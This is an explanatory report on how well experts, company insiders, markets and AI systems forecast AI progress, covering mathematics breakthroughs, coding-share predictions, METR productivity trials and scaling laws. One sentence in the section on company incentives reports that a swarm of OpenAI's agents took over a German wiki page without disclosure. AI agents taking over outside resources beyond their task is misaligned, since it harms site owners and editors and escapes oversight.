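Pokémon results improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one game in May after several months of play, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. At *Slay the Spire*, agents with software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

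Weddings were the clearest failure. Cotra thinks she would have heard if AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, because companies have a strong incentive to sell that service. She blames poor reliability and judgment, which matter more in a long project with many vendors. The birthday party puzzled her more, because AI seems able to do every part of the job, yet she could find no example of anyone letting it plan a whole party.

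Cotra left much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, so it should be read with some caution. Fable at first judged the four-minute video done, but when she pressed both models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. The "probably" for the visual novel is based on games that their sellers advertise as almost entirely AI-made, and Cotra suspects that people did more of the work than her test allows. The journal paper is ambiguous because AI had found the mathematics but, several people told her, could not yet explain it well enough to write the paper alone.

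She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes alone doesn't support that. If each task had a constant weekly chance of being completed, consistent with her stated probability for December, she should have expected between three and four successes by 13 August. The table has three, or five if both doubtful cases count. She based her conclusion largely on mathematics, where AI had gone well beyond the two tasks on her list.

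### What 277 experts expected in mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In August and September 2025, 277 of them estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

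LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but the experts disagreed widely.

| Deadline | Lowest quarter of experts | Median | Highest quarter | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more | 44.5% or more |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more | 65% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more | 95% or more |

Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. These experts also pointed to AI's gold medals at the 2025 olympiad and to rising scores on FrontierMath. They argued that mathematics suits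 AI because a computer can check the answer. They expected ordinary improvements to language models to be enough, with help from human mathematicians and Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify a proof step by step.

Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention Hassabis, or dismissed such statements as company talk. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems. A mathematician on the panel objected that gifted teenagers solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up whole careers. Models were still solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Many low forecasters thought language models could apply known methods but not invent new concepts, and some said inventing them would take an entirely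 new kind of AI. Reinforcement learning needs problems with a reward for success, and one expert doubted that anyone could build such training for mathematics beyond the level of the best humans.

Many of them also argued from history, since only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years and some of the others were more than a century old.

### What happened in 2026

At the olympiad in July, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42, a year after every model had failed the sixth problem. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 23% of LEAP's experts had predicted that FrontierMath would be saturated by the end of 2030.

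Research results came just as quickly. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems.

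OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had solved a Millennium problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the proof, which shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a singularity. OpenAI had heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and on 1 September it set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. It started with about 100 copies of the model, increased the number to 10,000, and ran them for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The model had been in training only since late August, so nobody could have tested it twelve weeks before the announcement.

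On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 26 October it announced three more results, described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). One extended the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to rotate a needle, from three dimensions to any number. OpenAI also said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists checked it. The committee accepted the proof in November.

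The remaining result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had assumed for decades. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods exist, but under the hypothesis, the number of steps must still grow like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's algorithm breaks this limit because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. It may still be far too slow to settle P versus NP, the question of whether a really fast method exists. Anthropic posted its own refutation, whose central idea an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. Two companies reaching the result within days of each other suggests that neither was merely lucky. None of the five questions in LEAP's second wave was about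 theoretical computer science, so the panel's forecasts can't be checked against this result.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, with Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after running several independent proof checkers. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. He called the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026).

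P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the other half of the Yang–Mills problem remain open.

### The LEAP question is still open too

LEAP will count a problem as solved only after the Clay Institute does. Five mathematicians in the field must also agree that AI's part in the work was original and important, and probably could not have been done without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains these terms in an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP.

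The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable refereed publication, survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If a journal published one of the proofs tomorrow, the two years would run until December 2028. So the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", unless Clay uses its power to change the rules. For a "yes" by the end of 2030, a journal must publish a proof by the end of 2028 and Clay must then act promptly. Clay took more than seven years to award the only prize so far.

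There are other obstacles to awarding the Clay prizes. Alpöge released computer code and a four-page note rather than a conventional paper. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code and its written paper do not contain the same proof, although Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided what to do about Riemann. Solving half of the Yang–Mills problem doesn't qualify, because Clay accepts only complete solutions.

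The condition that AI was necessary could also be hard to meet. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. It is more than 900 pages long, and he says it is far from ready. If it turns out to be correct, five mathematicians may hesitate to say that AI was necessary, though Claude's particular argument might still qualify.

When the 2027 question resolves as "no", an expert who said 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 50% will get 0.25. If the question were scored on whether AI has actually solved a Millennium problem, their scores would be 0.81 and 0.25. The official score will reward experts for reading the resolution criteria carefully, which is a real forecasting skill but not the one most readers of the survey care about.

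### How much does one surprise show?

One event can't refute a 10% forecast, but it can shift trust between forecasters who disagreed.

On the 2030 question, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and a quarter said 10% or less. Suppose that the proofs of 2026 count as a "yes". The optimists gave this outcome five times the probability that the sceptics did, so

odds for the optimists afterwards = odds beforehand × (0.5 / 0.1)

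A reader who had trusted both camps equally should now favour the optimists by five to one, or about 83%. The odds should be only five to four for a reader who had thought the sceptics four times as likely to be right.

If the chance is the same every year, 50% by the end of 2030 means about 12% for the first year, and 10% means about 2%. The early date therefore raises the ratio slightly, from five to about six. Even the optimists should have been surprised by a solution within twelve months, since their forecasts implied only about a 12% chance of one.

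The two proofs, like the benchmark results in the 2022 tournament, are far from independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply by five again for the Riemann hypothesis. But the second proof helps test the experts' reasons. The historical argument failed badly, and low scores on Tier 4 were a poor guide to the following year. The claim that AI would need an entirely new design also looks wrong, although OpenAI has published little about its model. It is harder to judge whether AI can invent new concepts. Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which Claude carried much further than he could. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say how much of it is new.

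### Who came closest?

Of the forecasters whose reasoning is public, Mayland did best. He gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He based the 2% on Clay's two-year rule, and gave 40%, about twice the panel's median, mainly because he took Hassabis seriously. Hassabis was right about the problem, but he was about two months too early and another company solved it. Mayland also thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it, because the systems DeepMind was already using would not get worse.

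Public forecasting sites did less well. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave AI a 38% chance on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A stricter version, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024), requires an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed paper. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

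Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Zvi collected the forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. As recently as July, Metaculus users predicted a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they predicted 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" five weeks before the proof. A Claude model put the chance of a proof in the next 40 days at 0.05% and wrote that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

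Two people did get the timing right. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200 with about six weeks to spare. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified the real proof. In the same story, Gödel's theorem is disproved the following February, which is impossible. So many people were posting predictions that someone was likely to get the date right by chance, and Schwartz's bet came with no reasons that anyone could check.

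Litt's other bet is more useful because he explained what he got wrong. In March 2025 he gave Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. He conceded in August 2026, before any such paper existed, because he expected one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he says he was wrong about the date and also wrong to assume that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and that it would need the abilities a human mathematician needs. Some of the missing abilities turned out to be easy to add, and others were unnecessary because the models know so much. Even so, in August he thought AI could do only a small part of what mathematicians do.

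Within a week of the proof, the probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% on a real-money prediction market. Zvi thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

### Dwarkesh Patel and the experts

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson said olympiad gold would be one more benchmark. Three years later, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel called that answer wise and correct, and asked whether AI might solve even a Millennium problem and still be unable to do much ordinary work. AI's difficulty navigating a wedding budget suggests that it might.

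By November Patel expected that gap to close sooner. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a video essay on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months, Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) quotes his forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

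The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. That progress is good evidence about AI research to the extent that AI research, like mathematics, produces results a computer can check quickly. Some AI research does, such as making a program run faster. Progress in mathematics is much weaker evidence about "every field", since many fields have nothing like Lean for checking whether a model is right.

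LEAP's experts changed their minds far less. In its June 2026 update, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 moves the experts' overall median to the late 2050s.

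LEAP's forecasts differ from Patel's partly because of how the survey defines AGI. A system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it does. Timing also contributes to the difference, because the survey closed on 11 May, nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, and its respondents had seen none of the proofs that changed Patel's mind.

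## Do engineers inside the laboratories see further ahead than others?

Engineers at a frontier company can usually see its next model two or three months before the public does. Beyond that, there is little evidence that they predict better than well-informed outsiders, and several of the best-known predictions from company leaders came true late or haven't come true yet.

### What only insiders know

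Companies rarely publish how long their staff have had a model before its release, but a few dates give a rough idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes experiments on Astra-class models from 20 July, a little over six weeks before the company released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff about their work with Claude Mythos Preview. The public got access to Fable 5, a model in the same class, at least ten weeks later.

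The lead isn't always that long. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was testing prototypes and components but had no complete system much more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. If that was true, what an OpenAI engineer knew that month beyond the public systems was mostly about unfinished work.

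Insiders also know which experiments have failed. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed its largest model, Behemoth, from June to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it. Meta's staff knew about the trouble before outsiders did, but the company had been planning a June release, so its managers had misjudged their own model only a few months ahead.

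Outsiders know the rough scale of computing plans, since Altman has announced commitments of about $1.4 trillion for roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, but they don't know how a company divides its chips from week to week. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while other models got 17% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Someone who knew this in August could have predicted a delay to Astra and little change in OpenAI's total training, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures until September.

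These dates suggest that engineers inside the laboratories see a finished model roughly six to fourteen weeks before outsiders do. Small experiments may give them some warning of the model after that, but no published dates show how much. A company makes six or seven releases in a year, so an engineer who has seen the next one or two still has to guess at the rest.

The advantage also covers only one company. The top position changes hands about every seven weeks, and an engineer at OpenAI learns about Anthropic's next model when everyone else does. Even within a company, people mostly see their own team's work. In autumn 2025 an Anthropic employee told a conference that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* calls this false and estimates that AI was writing 90% of the code on a minority of teams and nearer 50% across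 the company. The employee may have worked on one of those teams.

Researchers can have access to a model without knowing everything it can do. When OpenAI's researchers set their new model to work on the Millennium problems, Noam Brown didn't expect it to solve any of them.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". A caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), published the same week, omits the "may" and states that AI will write all code within a year.

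Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, charitably took him to mean Anthropic's own code and counted the lines that engineers merged into the shared codebase. Its estimate for October 2025, seven months after the prediction, was about 50%. Including single-use scripts would bring the figure closer to 90%. That autumn, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but he limited it to "many teams" when his interviewer repeated the claim.

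The share of code written by AI kept rising. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. According to Anthropic's own data, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are counted. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that 90% might well be right for all the world's new code, though that was a guess, not a measurement.

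Comparing Amodei's predictions with a forecast of no change gives a rough score, assuming that AI wrote 3% of Anthropic's merged code at the start. In October 2025, his prediction of 90% was about 40 points too high and the no-change forecast was about 47 points too low, so he did only slightly better. If "essentially all" means 95%, his second prediction was at most 15 points too high in May 2026, when the no-change forecast was at least 77 points too low. He was right about the direction and roughly right about the size of the change, but much too early. This score is generous because he said only that the second prediction "may" come true.

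In October 2025 Redwood Research expected the 90% mark to be reached nine to fifteen months after the original prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. That was either right or slightly too early, depending on how one counts. An outsider therefore predicted better than the head of the company, but had seven more months of evidence.

### An intern by September

In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs assigned by people, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

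OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, and that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers had far more computing power too. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

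OpenAI made all these measurements itself and used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Outsiders can't rerun the analysis, but OpenAI's claim is believable.

If OpenAI is right, it named the correct month more than ten months ahead, a better result than Amodei's. But a target is easier to hit than a forecast, because the company can move people and chips towards it and then decide what counts as success. According to The Decoder, the original announcement said the intern would significantly accelerate research, but the definition OpenAI used in September covers only what tasks the system can do. OpenAI thinks agents are speeding up its research but warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as its usage figures.

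### Musk's dates for Grok

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, often gives dates for its Grok models.

| When Musk said it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than humans by the next year | It did not happen in 2025 |
| July 2024 | Grok 3 by the end of 2024 | xAI released it on 17 February 2025 |
| 13 February 2025 | Grok 3 within weeks | xAI released it four days later |
| November 2025 | Grok 5 in early 2026 | Still unreleased in November 2026 |
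| September 2026 | Grok 4.8 to finish training that week | Reinforcement learning was still under way on 10 November |

Musk made the clearly correct forecast when Grok 3 was nearly ready. He was already calling it "scary smart" in Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025), so he had presumably used it.

Grok 5's expected release is hardly any closer than it was a year ago. When Musk scheduled it for early 2026, then a few months away, he promised "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. On 10 November 2026, he predicted that it "should exceed Opus 5.5", an Anthropic model, in "2 or 3 months", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reported.

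The last row, Musk's claim about Grok 4.8, is harder to score. *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the claim in mid-September. By November the model had finished pretraining, the main training run, so Musk may have been right if that was the stage he meant. In the same September exchange he suggested that Grok 4.9 might match Astra or Fable and that Grok 5 would be the one to reach AGI. Neither prediction can be scored yet.

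### Reasons to promise and reasons to conceal

A company that is raising money, hiring and selling subscriptions benefits when people believe its next model will be extraordinary, and it loses little if its prediction comes true a year late. Fortune (2024) observed that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell. Redwood Research sees a similar incentive for Amodei, who benefits if people think that AI is moving fast and that he predicted it. It also sees a downside to being wrong, because part of Anthropic's plan for preventing a catastrophe depends on people trusting what the company reports about its models.

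Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Rivals could copy a successful experiment, and officials might act on a worrying one. Companies sometimes keep embarrassing events quiet too. Fortune reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

Both incentives make public predictions a poor guide to what engineers privately expect. An engineer who correctly expected Behemoth to disappoint had good reason not to say so publicly. The misses above are evidence against trusting the dates chief executives give, but much weaker evidence against the forecasts of the people who run the experiments. Statements against a company's interest, such as Musk's admission that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, deserve more trust.

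Redwood Research trusts precise figures in a system card, the technical document that a company publishes with a model, more than remarks in interviews. It would like companies to make more predictions about the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria for judging them, and worries that mocking failed predictions will discourage this. That seems right, since Amodei's prediction was useful largely because it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

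### Misjudging the present

A forecast starts from an estimate of how things are now, and even people who use AI tools every day can get that wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR tested this. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

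The measure was the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer than they would have without AI.

Becker and colleagues also described the study in detail to outside experts and asked them to predict the result. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier companies, predicted 38%. The machine-learning experts had no visible advantage from knowing how the models work, and both groups were further off than the programmers. The 38% combines the predictions of company staff and academics, so we can't tell how accurate the company staff were on their own.

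The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgment. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their code extremely well and used early-2025 tools, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slows down other programmers or that later models would have the same effect.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger.

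METR had trouble with the study because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Some ran several agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

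Suppose a programmer has two ten-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for one and make no difference to the other. AI would save a quarter of the total time, but if the programmer submits only the second task, the experiment will show no effect. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it.

Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the question, partly because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold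 gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

People inside the companies probably also overestimate how much AI increases their output. In Anthropic's March poll, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview gave them about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's research as one reason. Its engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this also overstates their productivity gain.

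### How a wrong starting point spoils a forecast

An error about the present affects a forecast from its first day. Suppose that AI's real effect on productivity grows by a factor g each year, and a forecaster overestimates today's effect by a factor k. The forecaster will then expect every later milestone too early, by

ln k / ln g years

In the 2025 trial, k was 119/80, or about 1.5. METR's survey gives two possible values for g. On one question, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. If growth continues at last year's reported rate, the forecaster will be about eleven months early. If it slows to the rate respondents expected for the coming year, the error will be almost two years.

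Exaggeration on that scale is enough to ruin a twelve-month forecast of when something will happen, and *AI 2027* made a mistake of this kind with its research speed-up. The growth rate may still be accurate, because if people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the factor cancels out when one year is divided by the next. It doesn't cancel if the exaggeration grows as the models improve, and nobody has measured whether it does. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people, which would at least show whether their forecasts for 2027 match what they report that year.

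### Superforecasters, markets and AI systems

Other forecasters lack inside information but have more practice estimating probabilities. Practice alone isn't enough, since superforecasters did worse than subject experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Traders in prediction markets have also been slow to anticipate large changes, such as the mathematics results of 2026.

AI systems are now serious competitors in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions come from public forecasting sites. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that the best system came from the company Cassi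 AI. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

"Parity" here means that the difference between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. For Cassi AI the p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of systems that answered different questions two years later. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

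Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench study, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system that relied heavily on the market did about as well as the market, while Good Judgment's forecasters did better.

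Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint about the old baseline is fair. The evidence of copying is weaker because GPT-4.5 is an old model and nobody has shown that the current leading models also copy.

Metaculus ran a test that avoids some of these problems. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, at the same time, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus combined the ten highest-ranked bots into one team and the professionals into another. On its head-to-head scale, zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the humans were better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

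The humans won by a narrow margin that could easily be chance. They did better individually, with nine of the ten beating every bot. That was before Fable 5 and Astra came out. The best of Metaculus's own bots used GPT-5.1, so bots that use newer models may well have caught up.

Neither contest shows that anyone, human or machine, is good at forecasting AI. ForecastBench's dataset questions come from Wikipedia and from sources on armed conflict, economics and finance. Metaculus included AI as one of 17 categories but published no separate score for it. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. All the Metaculus questions resolved between January and May, so even a clear win for the bots would not have been evidence of skill at forecasting a year ahead.

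## Why does a predictable training loss not tell engineers what a model will be able to do?

Engineers at a frontier company forecast a planned model's training loss, which is its average error on text, by training a series of small models, measuring how the loss falls as computing power rises, and extending the curve. Few outsiders can afford to do this. The method works very well for the loss, less well for test scores, and least well for useful work, because there are several steps between the loss and a finished job, and most of them add uncertainty.

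### The scaling law for loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Averaging over a huge number of tokens gives the training loss L, which depends on C, the number of calculations in the training run:

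L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word. The constant a sets how much avoidable loss there is on top of L₀ at a given C, and b sets how quickly that avoidable loss shrinks as C grows.

Suppose L₀ is 1.7, b is 0.15, and a small model has a loss of 2.7, so that 1.0 of its loss is avoidable. Ten times the computing power cuts the avoidable loss to 0.71, and ten thousand times cuts it to 0.25, for a total loss of 1.95. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 7% to 14%, but engineers can't tell from these figures whether the larger model can repair software.

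Training loss is predictable partly because it averages over so many tokens, but the same averaging hides changes in particular abilities. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to zero as it learns to add, the average falls by 0.00003, which is too little to notice on a graph. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

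Even the loss takes some skill to predict. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, as computing power increases, model size should grow much faster than the amount of training text, and developers who followed them gave their models too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of the trouble with small models to poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each batch of text. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

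### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction of training loss. Shortly after the main training run began, engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. They based the prediction on models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, without any partial results from the run itself, and it was very accurate.

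The engineers also tried to predict GPT-4's skill at solving the short Python programming problems in HumanEval. They registered their predictions before training finished, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as good except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

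The formula was similar to the one for loss, but it needed an estimate of how often each small model solved each problem. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method can predict how much better a model will get at something that small models can occasionally do, but not whether it will gain an ability that they don't have.

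On Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had become less accurate as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further drop in accuracy for GPT-4, but its accuracy rose.

### From the loss to a right answer

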